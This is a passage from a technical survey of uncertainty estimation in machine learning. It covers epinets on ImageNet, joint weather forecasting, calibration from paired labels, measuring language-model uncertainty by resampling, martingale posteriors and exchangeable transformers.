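The theorem proves nothing about deep networks, because it assumes a known noise level, a correct prior and a loss with a single minimum. It also relies on the label perturbations, which the epinets for image classification leave out because image labels contain so little noise. Osband and colleagues describe the theorem as a sanity check.

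### One hundred networks against one epinet on ImageNet

The main experiment used ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Osband and colleagues trained 100 separate copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and combined them into ensembles of up to 100. They also added epinets to four trained and frozen ResNets with 50 to 200 layers. Each epinet had a 30-dimensional index $z$ and a learnable part with one hidden layer of 50 units. The prior network combined a random copy of that small network with 30 small random networks that took the image directly as input. Each training step used five random values of $z$, and each prediction was an average over 1,000.

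Adding an epinet barely changed a ResNet's classification error or marginal log loss. But it reduced the joint log loss on dyadic batches of ten enough for a single ResNet with an epinet to clearly beat the ensemble of 100, with fewer parameters than two ensemble members combined. The 1,000 passes through the epinet accounted for less than half the total computation. For marginal log loss, a larger ResNet was a better use of parameters than an ensemble of small ones.

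Four other methods, tuned for joint log loss, also did worse than the epinet. The best of them, which models how label noise varies between images, came close to the 100-member ensemble. Osband and colleagues note that this method can be written as a particular form of epinet. In further tests, increasing the index dimension improved joint log loss but not necessarily marginal log loss, and setting the scale of the prior networks too high quickly worsened the results.

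The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the 100 networks had no prior functions, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the epinet's design from the benefit of having a prior function. The Testbed comparison did include ensembles with prior functions, and the epinet still did well there for the amount of computation it used. Second, as noted earlier, dyadic batches contain only copies or near-copies of two photographs, so a good score on them is weak evidence that the model's joint predictions capture which different photographs are likely to share an error.

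### What later tests found

In *Robustness of Epinets against Distributional Shifts*, Lu, Osband and colleagues (2022) tested the same trained models on unusual images. One set contains photographs chosen to fool a ResNet-50, and another contains ImageNet photographs with 16 kinds of artificial corruption. On both, the epinet's joint log loss was again far better than that of plain ResNets and ensembles of up to 30 models. Its marginal results were similar to the base network's or slightly better, and its accuracy on the first set was still below 10%.

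A third set of images shows objects that belong to none of the 1,000 classes. A model should be less confident about these images than about ordinary ones, but the plain ResNets and the ensembles were more confident. The epinet was only slightly better, and ranking images by its confidence was little better than chance at finding the unfamiliar ones. The ranking used the highest class probability, which is a marginal prediction. It ignored disagreement between values of $z$, so the test didn't use the information that the epinet adds.

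The choice of prior network also matters a great deal. In *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*, a study on choosing drug candidates, Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues (2025) compared several epinets on artificial functions with 1 to 64 inputs. The epinets had nearly the same marginal log loss, but only those whose prior networks suited the functions had good joint log loss. The best prior network was pretrained. For each $z$, the researchers drew a random function from a modified Gaussian process and trained the network to reproduce it. They then froze the network. The test functions came from the same kind of process, so the result shows how much a good prior can help, but not how well one can choose a prior for a new problem.

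### Weather models trained one place at a time

A shared random input can also represent randomness in the world. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) describes Functional Generative Networks (FGN), which forecast global weather up to 15 days ahead in six-hour steps. At each step, the network takes the two previous weather states and 32 random numbers and produces about 87 million values covering the globe. The 32 numbers adjust the network's internal layers in the same way at every location. Drawing new numbers gives another possible state of the weather.

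The training score considers one variable at one place at a time. It is the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS),

$$\mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}|X - X'|,$$

where $y$ is the outcome and $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast. The first term favours draws close to the outcome, and the second favours spread, so the lowest expected score goes to the correct marginal distribution. The epinet's loss, by contrast, scores the function for each $z$ separately and gives no credit for spread. FGN can therefore use its random numbers to represent weather that is unpredictable given the model's inputs.

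The score doesn't measure dependence between places. If a forecast gives the temperatures in two towns a variance of 1 each, changing their correlation from 0 to 0.8 leaves the score the same but raises the variance of their average from 0.5 to 0.9. A separate model for each town could get the best possible score with no dependence between the forecasts. Alet and colleagues speculate that FGN does better because 32 numbers cannot vary millions of outputs independently, so the easiest way to get all the marginals right is to learn how the outputs vary together.

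They tested FGN on the weather of 2023 against GenCast, a leading model trained explicitly on the joint distribution of the next weather state. Each model produced 56 forecasts for each starting time. Some of the tests require the right dependence:

| Quantity forecast | Average improvement in CRPS over GenCast |
|---|---|
| One variable at one place | 6.5% |
| Averages over regions 120 to 3,828 km across | 8.7% |
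| Maximums over such regions | 7.5% |
| Wind speed, from its two components | 4.8% |
| Difference between two pressure levels | 7.8% |

For forecasts of roughly three to five days, FGN also predicted the average path of tropical cyclones about as accurately as GenCast did with one day less lead time. All of these gains partly reflect better marginals, so they don't isolate the effect of dependence. Shuffling the 56 forecasts separately at each place would leave the first row's score unchanged, and any loss in the other rows would measure how much the dependence contributes.

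The 32 shared numbers may also create false correlations between neighbouring places. Alet and colleagues suspect that this explains why some humidity forecasts at long lead times had a faint honeycomb pattern that follows the network's internal grid. They also had to replace one trained network because some of its forecasts became unstable.

### Two sources of dependence between places

FGN represents ignorance about the right model separately, with an ensemble of four networks trained from different starting weights. Each forecast uses one network throughout its 15 days but draws new random numbers at every step. If $j$ is the network, the covariance between the weather at places $a$ and $b$ is

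$$\operatorname{Cov}(Y_a, Y_b) = \mathbb{E}_j\big[\operatorname{Cov}(Y_a, Y_b \mid j)\big] + \operatorname{Cov}_j\big(\mathbb{E}[Y_a \mid j],\, \mathbb{E}[Y_b \mid j]\big).$$

The first term is physical dependence. Even with a perfect model of the weather, a forecaster may not know whether a storm will arrive on Tuesday, and if it does, it will soak two neighbouring towns together. The joint formula for coins has no such term, because it treats outcomes as independent once $\theta$ is known. The second term comes from ignorance of the correct model. If one network predicts that storms move faster than they do, it will make related errors for both towns, this month and next.

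More training data should shrink the second term but not the first. Better measurements of the current weather could shrink the first, because FGN's random numbers also represent details missing from its inputs.

The evidence for FGN's joint skill mostly concerns physical dependence. A smaller version with one network, trained only on single steps, still beat GenCast on more than 90% of single-place targets and generally did better on the regional and combined quantities too. Four networks can represent at most $\ln 4$, or 1.39 nats, of uncertainty about which one is right. The regional scores also evaluate each forecast separately, so they can't show whether a network's errors persist from one month to the next. To test that, one could reweight the four networks according to their forecasts for one month, as Kirsch and colleagues did with dropout masks, and check whether the new weights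 improve the next month's forecasts.

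## Learning from two or more answers to the same question

The training scores for the epinet and FGN evaluate one outcome at a time, so they do little to check the dependence between predicted outcomes. A second, independent label for the same input gives direct evidence about that dependence, at least for repeated outcomes at that input.

### One label per X-ray

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, give the example of a model that predicts from an X-ray whether a bone will need a cast. The scans for which it predicts 50% may all be ambiguous, or half may show bones that clearly need a cast and half bones that clearly don't, with the model unable to tell which are which. If each scan appears once with one label, the labels look like tosses of a fair coin in both cases. No amount of such data will distinguish the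 two cases without some further feature of the scans that predicts the labels.

Let $p$ be the true probability of a cast for a scan, and suppose that $p$ has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$ across the group. The probability that a single label is "cast" is

$$P(Y = 1) = \mathbb{E}[p] = \mu,$$

so every distribution of $p$ with the same mean produces the same labels. Here $\sigma^2$ measures epistemic uncertainty in a slightly different sense from before. It is the variance of the true probability among inputs that get the same prediction, whether the model fails to separate them for lack of data or because it is too simple.

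Bayesian models get epistemic uncertainty from single labels only because their priors link different inputs, so that one scan's label is evidence about similar scans. If the assumed link is wrong, the uncertainty can be wrong too. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) fitted a Gaussian process and an ensemble to a large sample from a curve that in places varied too quickly for either model to fit. Both made confident but wrong predictions there.

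### Training a network to report its own uncertainty

One could try to train a network to output a distribution $Q$ over the unknown probability, as evidential networks do, and choose a loss that rewards an honest $Q$. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, prove that the usual losses don't do this. The simplest averages an ordinary loss over $Q$:

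$$\mathbb{E}_{p \sim Q}\big[-\ln p(y)\big].$$

Like the epinet's loss, this one does not reward disagreement, so the best $Q$ is always a single point. After two heads and one tail, for example, the best $Q$ puts all its probability on a bias of 2/3.

A common remedy adds a penalty of $\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, \text{uniform})$ to the loss for each example. For a coin that has landed heads a fraction $h$ of the time, the $Q$ that minimizes the loss is a beta distribution with parameters $1 + h/\lambda$ and $1 + (1-h)/\lambda$. This is the posterior from a uniform prior after $1/\lambda$ tosses, regardless of how many tosses there really were. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the network is as uncertain after a million tosses as it should be after ten.

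Bengs and colleagues prove more generally that the reported uncertainty never vanishes if $\lambda$ is too large and is zero from the start if $\lambda$ is too small. In their simulations with squared error, the reported uncertainty after 10,000 tosses was nearly the same for a coin with a 50% chance of heads as for one with a 5% chance, even though 10,000 tosses determine the second coin's chance of heads more than twice as precisely.

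Setting $\lambda = 1/n$ after $n$ tosses would give the right answer for log loss. But they point out that the uncertainty then comes from outside the learner. For images, it isn't clear what $n$ should be, since it depends on how many training images count as similar to the new one.

Tests that use single labels have the same limitation. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes *epistemic calibration*, which requires that among all inputs with the same predicted distribution $Q$, the frequency of "yes" equals the mean of $Q$. This is stricter than ordinary calibration because it separates inputs with the same mean but different spreads. But suppose a model confuses the fair and fixed coins, reporting a bias of exactly 0.5 for each fixed coin and an even mixture of 0 and 1 for each fair one. Both groups land heads half the time, so the model passes. Hoarau proves that for any model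 that passes, the spread carries no information about the label beyond what the mean gives. The criterion is therefore useful for checking the means, but it can't confirm that the spreads are right.

### What a second label adds

Now let two doctors label each scan independently. Given the scan, each orders a cast with probability $p$, so

$$P(Y_1 = Y_2 = 1) = \mathbb{E}[p^2] = \mu^2 + \sigma^2.$$

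The second label supplies the second moment of $p$, and the covariance between the two labels is $\sigma^2$. The probability that the doctors agree is $1 - 2\mu(1-\mu) + 2\sigma^2$. Among 1,000 scans with a prediction of 50%, the doctors should agree on about 500 if every scan is ambiguous, all 1,000 if every scan is clear, and about 667 if $p$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

Smaller spreads are harder to detect. If $p$ has a standard deviation of 0.1 across the scans, the expected number of agreements is 520, only 1.3 standard errors above 500.

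Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, extend this to models that output a different mean and variance for each input. They fit one curve that predicts $Y_1$ from the model's outputs and another that predicts the product $Y_1 Y_2$. The first curve gives the correct mean, and subtracting its square from the second gives the correct variance, so the two curves can test and repair the model's uncertainty estimates. They also add a little random noise to the model's outputs, which smooths the curves. With this noise, they prove that the error in the measured miscalibration shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ pairs, and that no method can do much better.

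All of this depends on the two labels being independent given the input. If the second doctor has read the first one's report, the two doctors will agree too often, and the calculation will count ambiguity as ignorance. Copying a single label, as the dyadic benchmarks do with real datasets, is the extreme case because the copies always agree. Some outcomes, such as whether a particular patient recovers, happen only once, so no second label can be collected.

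### A model that may look at the first answer

Johnson and colleagues train a model on pairs of answers to the same question, using the ordinary joint log loss. The model predicts the first answer $y_1$ from the question $x$, then the second answer $y_2$ from both $x$ and $y_1$. They compare seeing $y_1$ to a student cheating by peeking at someone else's answer. A student who already knows how the experts would answer gains nothing from one expert's reply, so if seeing $y_1$ changes the model's prediction of $y_2$, the model didn't already know how they would answer.

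To apply this to a new question, nobody needs a real first answer. One takes a possible answer $y$ and compares its probability $\hat p(y \mid x)$ with $\hat p(y \mid y, x)$, the probability that the second answer is $y$ given that the first was. The estimated variance of the true probability is

$$\hat V(y \mid x) = \hat p(y \mid x)\,\big[\hat p(y \mid y, x) - \hat p(y \mid x)\big],$$

and the ratio

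$$C(y \mid x) = \frac{\hat p(y \mid x)}{\hat p(y \mid y, x)}$$

serves as a measure of confidence. For correct predictions about the three coins, they are:

| Coin | Heads | Heads, given one head | $\hat V$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Unknown bias | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.083 | 0.75 |
| Fixed | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Johnson and colleagues prove that a model is calibrated on pairs exactly when its single predictions are calibrated and its covariances match how the true probabilities vary within each group. For such a model, the average squared error of $\hat p(y \mid x)$ equals the average of $\hat V$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the true probability is within $\sqrt{\hat V/\beta}$ of the prediction for at least a fraction $1 - \beta$ of inputs. For example, if $\hat V$ is 0.0005, the true probability is within 0.1 of the prediction for at least 95% of inputs.

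A second guarantee concerns answers that no expert would ever give, meaning those with a true probability of zero. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives $\mathbb{E}[p]^2 \le \mathbb{E}[p^2]\,P(p > 0)$, and so

$$P(p > 0) \ge \frac{\mathbb{E}[p]^2}{\mathbb{E}[p^2]} = C.$$

A system that answers only when $C$ is at least 0.95 will therefore give an impossible answer at most 5% of the time. The fixed coin meets the bound exactly, since "heads" is impossible for half of these coins.

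Both guarantees assume calibration on pairs, which training doesn't ensure. For yes-or-no answers, a held-out set of pairs can correct $\hat V$ without any assumption about the data. The correction uses the product of the prediction errors, $(y_1 - \hat p)(y_2 - \hat p)$. The labels are independent given the input, so the noise cancels and the expected product is $(p - \hat p)^2$, the squared error that $\hat V$ should match. If the products average twice $\hat V$, the variances are about half as large as they should be. Johnson and colleagues compute an upper confidence limit for the ratio of the average product to the average $\hat V$, and multiply the variances by it. With only one label per input, an earlier result shows that useful intervals of this kind are impossible without assumptions about the data.

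### Photographs, digits of π and a frozen lake

Their main test uses CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs that at least 50 people each labelled, so the true label frequencies are almost known. They trained or tuned on half of the photographs and tested on the other half. Every method got the same labels, but only the pair-trained models saw two labels for a photograph as a pair. A good variance estimate should match the actual squared error. The figures add up all ten classes:

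| Method | Estimated variance | Actual squared error | Average mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of eight | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.039 |
| Epinet | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.056 |
| Evidential network | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.377 |
| Network that assumes no ambiguity | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.076 |
| Pair-trained network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.018 |
| Pair-trained network with distance-aware features | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.009 |

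The last network matched the ensemble's accuracy of 94.9%. A harder version of the task scrambled the middle of each image and added classes. The ensemble's squared error nearly tripled, to 0.148, but its estimated variance stayed at 0.014, because errors that all eight members share don't appear as disagreement. The best pair-trained network's estimate was 0.153, and its actual squared error was 0.150. Multiplying the ensemble's disagreement by a constant could correct its average on one of the tasks but not on both.

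This comparison is slightly unfair to the other methods, because their training does not connect their variances to this squared error. It still shows that people who have paired labels should use them as pairs.

The same method works for text. Johnson and colleagues trained a small language model with 19 million parameters to answer requests such as "Tell me about digit 24 of π" with a randomly chosen true statement. The statement might name the digit, spell it, or give only the number of letters in its name. A true statement can be unusual, so a low probability is a poor sign of error. The researchers sampled 120 statements for each of the first 3,000 digits. The share of false statements was usually slightly below the bound of $1 - C$. Rejecting statements by $C$ left fewer errors than rejecting them by probability, or about as many. This also compared well with grouping answers by meaning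 and keeping those from large groups.

But $C$ can't exceed 1 for a calibrated model, and for some malformed statements it was above 10,000. The researchers recommend rejecting answers whose $C$ is far from 1 in either direction.

In a third experiment, a model imitated experts who cross a frozen lake and always know which patch of ice is unsafe. The model could see the patch only half the time. When the patch was hidden, the model sometimes chose a shortcut across the unsafe ice under ordinary imitation. One expert's path shows where the ice is safe, so $C$ was low for the risky shortcuts, and with the filter the model chose paths around the lake.

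### What *k* labels can establish

Two labels per input give the mean and variance of $p$ within a group but not its whole distribution. Ahdritz and colleagues call a model *higher-order calibrated* if its predicted distribution of $p$ matches the true distribution among all inputs that receive the same prediction. Its estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty are then both correct on average over the group.

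To test this with finite data, they use sets of $k$ independent labels per input, which they call *k-snapshots*. A model is *kth-order calibrated* if it predicts the correct distribution of snapshots. For $k = 1$ this is ordinary calibration, and for $k = 2$ it is the property that Johnson and colleagues study. The distribution of $k$ yes-or-no labels determines only the first $k$ moments of $p$.

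That limit matters for long runs. Suppose that in one group of coins the bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and in another it is either 0.211 or 0.789 with equal probability. The two distributions have the same mean, variance and third moment:

| Quantity | Any bias from 0 to 1 | Bias of 0.211 or 0.789 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of two heads | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Probability of three heads | 0.250 | 0.250 |
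| Probability of four heads | 0.200 | 0.194 |
| Probability of ten heads | 0.091 | 0.047 |
| Average entropy given the bias, in nats | 0.500 | 0.516 |

No number of tosses in pairs or threes could distinguish the two groups, yet their probabilities of ten heads differ by a factor of almost two. The split into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty differs less between the groups. Two labels are enough to determine the split if aleatoric uncertainty is measured by $4p(1-p)$ instead of entropy, because $4p(1-p)$ is quadratic in $p$. Entropy needs more labels in principle, but here its values for the two groups are close.

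Ahdritz and colleagues prove that the gap between kth-order and full calibration is at most $c/(2\sqrt{k})$ for $c$ classes, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 2. With 100 labels per input, the bound is 0.1 for two classes and 0.5 for ten. The number of inputs needed also grows with both $k$ and $c$. By their formula, estimating the distribution of snapshots in one group to within 0.1 with 95% probability requires about 1,000 pairs of labels with two classes and 8,200 pairs with ten. With ten classes and sets of five labels, it requires 278,000 sets.

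They also describe a way to add this kind of uncertainty to an ordinary classifier. The method sorts inputs into groups by the model's prediction, collects snapshots for each group, and uses the observed mixture of snapshots as the new prediction for every input in that group. In a test on CIFAR-10H with 100 groups, defined by the most likely class and its probability, larger snapshots gave more accurate estimates of how much people disagree, and using more than two labels per snapshot clearly helped. The images with the most epistemic uncertainty mostly showed objects from odd angles or in close crops, which people recognise easily, while those with the most aleatoric uncertainty were mostly blurred or otherwise unclear.

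The guarantee applies to a group of images, not to any one image in it, and the epistemic term depends on how coarse the groups are. A model that gave every image the same prediction could be perfectly calibrated in this sense, with a large and correct epistemic term. Repeated labels for single images also don't show whether errors on different images are correlated.

Repeated labels are easy to get when a small model is trained to imitate a larger one, because the larger model can answer the same question many times. The small model then estimates how far its predictions are from the larger model's, even where the larger model is wrong.

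### Asking a language model twice

Some questions have one good answer, such as "What is the capital of France?", and others have hundreds, such as "Name a city in France." Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Certainty* that uncertainty estimates for language models work well on questions with one right answer but are close to random on ambiguous ones. When there is one right answer, any spread in the model's answers is a sign of ignorance, so there is no need to separate ignorance from the variety of good answers. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) reports that information about whether a question is ambiguous improved error prediction for every model, dataset and uncertainty measure in its experiments.

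Sampling several answers in separate conversations doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Those samples are independent by construction, so they reveal only the marginal prediction. In *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM* (2024), Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues proposed putting earlier answers in the prompt instead. *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) adapts their method to computer programs, with these steps:

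1. Sample several answers and record the probability that the model gives each one.
2. Append an answer to the original prompt and ask for another.
3. Group answers that are equivalent, and add up their probabilities.
4. Compute the mutual information between the first and second answers, and treat a high value as a warning.

Let $Q(y_1, y_2)$ be the joint distribution that results. Its mutual information is the total correlation for two outcomes, which is also the smallest KL divergence from $Q$ to any product. If the right answers are independent given the question, their true distribution $P$ is a product, so

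$$\mathrm{KL}(Q \,\|\, P) \ge I[Y_1; Y_2].$$

High mutual information therefore proves that $Q$ is wrong, without anyone knowing the right answer.

Low mutual information proves much less. It can't exceed the entropy of a single answer, so a model that always gives the same wrong answer scores zero. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026) argues that most current methods measure whether a model's answers are consistent, not whether they are correct. In a coding example from the paper, all the programs from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct fell into one group, so their mutual information is zero, as it would be if every program had the same bug.

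### Copying from the prompt

A high value can also mislead, because language models tend to repeat text from their prompts. Suppose a question has two equally good answers, and a model gives each a probability of 0.5, but when one of them is already in the prompt, the model repeats it 90% of the time. The mutual information is 0.37 nats, even though the model's probabilities for the first answer are exactly right. The inequality still holds, but all of the error is in how the model responds to the longer prompt, which isn't used when someone asks the question only once.

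Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, tested whether the kind of uncertainty affects how readily a model copies an answer from its prompt. They first trained a model of about 100 million parameters on artificial questions. Some had a fixed answer, chosen at random, and others had a new random answer each time. When the researchers put an answer in the prompt, the model adopted it for questions with a fixed answer, even if it was wrong, and ignored it for the others. But the training prompts sometimes repeated a question, so this model had in effect trained on pairs of answers to the same question.

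The results were weaker with ordinary language models. The researchers took words in Wikipedia articles that a smaller LLaMA model was uncertain about, and used a larger one to classify that uncertainty. They counted it as epistemic if the larger model was nearly certain of the next word. Then they added each of the smaller model's likely next words to its prompt, followed by the original text again, and measured how certain it became. This measure scored 0.61 to 0.71 at distinguishing epistemic cases from the others, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The entropy of the smaller model's original prediction scored 0.52 to 0.56.

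In a further test, removing the document separator between the two copies reduced the score from 0.68 to 0.56. On the Pythia family of models, the method was barely better than chance. A simple classifier using the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model's internal activations scored 0.93 or more, so the model contained much more information about its uncertainty than copying revealed.

The copying objection is therefore serious for models that have only had ordinary training. In principle, training on pairs answers it, because copying the first answer when the second is independent of it raises the joint log loss. Training therefore discourages the copying that would cause false alarms. The evidence that this works for text comes from the experiment with the 19-million-parameter model and digits of π, and that model is very different from a current language model.

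*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) could be used to test this on current models. Its simulators write short memos about, for example, a company's finances, and give the exact probability of each outcome given the memo. The paper compared 16 models, each of which first saw 25 memos with known outcomes. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the exact probabilities for peer review decisions, and Sonnet 5.5 for loan defaults and for detecting hidden messages. This comparison scores one probability at a time, but the simulators could also draw two independent outcomes for the same memo, and one could show a model the first before asking about the second. A model that already gives the exact probability should not change it, so any change would be copying. Where a model's first probability is wrong, one could check whether seeing the outcome brings it closer to the exact one on average.

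## Sequence models that update on their own predictions

Showing a model one possible answer and then asking for another can be extended to many steps. The procedure starts with the observed data. Each step samples the next outcome from the model's prediction and adds it to the data as if someone had observed it, and the model then predicts again. After hundreds or thousands of steps, the sampled outcomes form one possible continuation of the data, which by the chain rule is a sample from the model's joint prediction.

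### Filling in the missing data

Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, build a method of statistical inference on this procedure. Since the full sequence of tosses would fix a coin's bias, they fill in the missing tosses instead of putting a prior on the bias. They call this *predictive resampling*:

1. Start with the $n$ observed outcomes and the model's prediction for the next one.
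2. Sample an outcome, add it to the data, and update the prediction.
3. Repeat until the data contain $N$ outcomes, where $N$ is much larger than $n$.
4. Compute the quantity of interest, such as an average or a median, from all $N$ outcomes.
5. Go back to the original data and repeat the whole process many times.

The spread of the results measures the epistemic uncertainty about the quantity. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that if the predictions are exact posterior predictives, the results converge to draws from the ordinary posterior as the continuations become infinitely long. Fong and colleagues call the distribution of the results the *martingale posterior*, even when the predictions don't come from any prior.

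The simplest prediction rule is to copy a random item from the data so far, including earlier copies. This is the Pólya urn again, which statisticians call the Bayesian bootstrap. The ordinary bootstrap also copies observed items, but it never adds the copies to the pool.

Without a prior, the Bayesian bootstrap gives the system with 1,000 failure-free trials a failure rate of exactly zero, as the resampled ensembles described earlier do. The method doesn't need an explicit prior, but its prediction rule then has to supply the assumptions that a prior would.

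### Where the spread comes from

Mittal and colleagues compare this multi-step procedure with *one-step inference*, their name for the product prediction. In their normal example, a single prediction has variance $\sigma^2 + \tau^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the unknown mean and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the noise. The long-run average has variance only $\sigma^2$ across continuations.

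With a flat prior and $n$ past outcomes, $\sigma^2$ is $\tau^2/n$, and one can follow the average step by step. After $k$ outcomes, the next one has variance $\tau^2(1 + 1/k)$ around the current average, and it moves the average by $1/(k+1)$ of its distance from it. The variance of that move is

$$\frac{\tau^2(1 + 1/k)}{(k+1)^2} = \tau^2\left(\frac1k - \frac1{k+1}\right).$$

The moves are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. After $M$ generated outcomes, the total is $\tau^2\big(\tfrac1n - \tfrac1{n+M}\big)$, which approaches the posterior variance $\tau^2/n$ as $M$ grows. If nobody feeds the outcomes back, every sample comes from the same starting prediction and the noise simply cancels. With ten past outcomes, the variance of the overall average, in units of $\tau^2$, is:

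| Generated outcomes | Fed back | Not fed back |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.009 |
| 1,000 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| Limit | 0.100 | 0 |

As with log loss, a plug-in prediction does nearly as well if the forecaster refits it after every generated outcome. The moves then have variance $\tau^2/(k+1)^2$, and these variances add up to $0.095\tau^2$, or 95% of the posterior variance.

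### Bandits and active learning

The theorem from Mittal and colleagues, given earlier, that expresses the information lost by one-step inference as a sum of mutual informations also covers labelled inputs, including linear regression and Gaussian processes. They also show how this loss can lead to worse decisions. Suppose a learner repeatedly chooses between a reward of exactly zero and a noisy reward known to average −0.5, with a standard deviation of 1. It uses Thompson sampling, which chooses the option that looks best in a random draw meant to represent what the learner does not know. If the draw is a single simulated reward, noise makes the worse option look better in 31% of rounds, however long the learner continues. This never happens if the draw is the average of an endless sequence of simulated rewards. With one-step draws, the *regret*, or reward lost compared with always choosing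 the better option, can therefore grow in proportion to the number of rounds, whereas with long-run averages it grows at most roughly as the square root of that number.

In one experiment, a small transformer predicted the rewards of two options with unknown average rewards and different amounts of noise. Averaging 100 generated rewards, rather than using a single one, reduced regret over 100 rounds by up to 60%. Another experiment tested active learning, where the learner chooses which labels to request. A learner that generated continuations of 20 labels matched the predictive performance of one-step inference with nearly ten times fewer requested labels.

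The active learning result depends on the task's uneven label noise. The inputs formed 100 clusters, some with much noisier labels than others, so a learner that chose inputs by total variance used its labeling budget on the noisy clusters. If all the labels had been equally noisy, ranking inputs by $\sigma^2 + \tau^2$ would have given the same order as ranking them by $\sigma^2$, and most of the advantage should have disappeared.

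### The martingale condition

One can feed outcomes back into any prediction rule, but the results won't always mean anything. Fong and colleagues set two conditions. The predictions must settle down as the continuation gets longer, and their limit, averaged over continuations, must equal the starting prediction, since generated data contain no new information about the world. Both conditions hold if

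$$\mathbb{E}\big[P_{k+1}(A) \mid y_{1:k}\big] = P_k(A)$$

for every event $A$ and every step $k$, where $P_k$ is the prediction after $k$ outcomes. In words, the current prediction is the average of the possible next predictions. Probabilists call such a sequence a *martingale*.

Laplace's rule satisfies the condition. After one head, the probability of another is 2/3. If the next toss is a head, which has probability 2/3, the probability rises to 3/4. If it is a tail, which has probability 1/3, the probability falls to 1/2. The weighted average of 3/4 and 1/2 is still 2/3.

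Every exchangeable model satisfies the condition, but so do some non-exchangeable ones. Satisfying it also doesn't guarantee the right amount of uncertainty. A forecaster who predicts 50:50 before every toss, regardless of earlier results, satisfies the condition. All of this forecaster's continuations have a long-run frequency of one half, so they show no epistemic uncertainty, which is correct for the fair coin but badly wrong for the fixed one.

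The condition is also not necessary. The refitted plug-in violates it slightly at every step, because averaging over its possible next predictions gives a distribution a little wider than the current one. But these discrepancies shrink fast enough that the continuation still converges. *Post-Corrected Raw-Score Martingale Posterior Sampling for von Mises-Fisher Models* (2026) lists recent extensions of the method to quantile regression, time series and mixture models.

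### Transformers trained on many small data sets

Statisticians used to design these prediction rules by hand. Ye and Namkoong (2024), in *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, point out that a transformer can learn one from data. It trains on many sequences, each with its own hidden $\theta$, to minimise the log loss of each item given the items before it. By the chain rule, these losses sum to the joint log loss of the whole sequence. The best possible predictor is therefore the posterior predictive, with the distribution of $\theta$ across the training sequences as its prior.

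Ye and Namkoong say that the argument applies only to units whose order doesn't matter. A patient's answers to a questionnaire might qualify, but the words within an answer don't.

In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) tested how close a real transformer comes to this ideal. They trained one on sequences of zeros and ones whose bias was equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, then gave it 5 ones and 27 zeros. The exact posterior for the bias has a mean of 0.18 and a standard deviation of 0.06, and the frequencies of ones in the sequences the transformer generated followed it closely. When the transformer started with no data, the frequencies were spread almost evenly from 0 to 1, as the prior requires.

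Its next single prediction could not have shown this, because a transformer certain that the bias was 0.18 would make the same prediction.

A transformer can learn a different prior from the one that generated its training data. If the training sequences come from a fixed list of hidden tasks, exact Bayesian prediction gives prior probability only to tasks on that list. Earlier studies had found that with enough tasks on the list, transformers instead predict as if any similar task were possible. With an intermediate number, they start out predicting this way and later specialise to the list. Aswadi and colleagues found the same two patterns in the generated continuations for coin-like sequences, linear regression and Markov chains.

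### Attention masks and exchangeability

Nothing in the design of an ordinary transformer makes it ignore order. It uses *attention*, which lets the representation of one item draw on other items, and a *mask* determines which ones. Under the usual *causal* mask, each item draws only on earlier ones. Several research groups have instead used a mask that lets all past items draw on each other, so shuffling them cannot change the next prediction. Ye and Namkoong compared such a mask with training on shuffled sequences and with adding a penalty for sensitivity to order. The mask worked best, and came much closer to the exact posterior with 41 times fewer parameters.

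Mittal and colleagues, who include Namkoong, later proved that this mask doesn't guarantee exchangeability. In one of their examples, the first two outcomes are independent, and each is 1 with probability 2/3. The third is 0 with a probability equal to the average of the first two. Swapping the first two leaves the prediction for the third unchanged, as the mask requires. But the sequence 1, 1, 0 has probability

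$$\tfrac23 \times \tfrac23 \times 1 = \tfrac49,$$

while 0, 1, 1 has probability

$$\tfrac13 \times \tfrac23 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac19.$$

An exchangeable model must give both the same probability. The example also breaks the martingale condition, because the third outcome is 0 with overall probability 2/3, while each of the others is 0 with probability 1/3.

They also trained small transformers that differed only in their mask, using data from Gaussian processes. On sequences no longer than those in training, the two versions had about the same joint log loss. After training on sequences of up to 15 items, the causal version did about 10% better on longer ones, and it used training data up to 20% more efficiently. This seems to contradict the earlier result, but Ye and Namkoong compared their mask with much larger models that learned to ignore order in other ways, not with an otherwise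 identical causal model.

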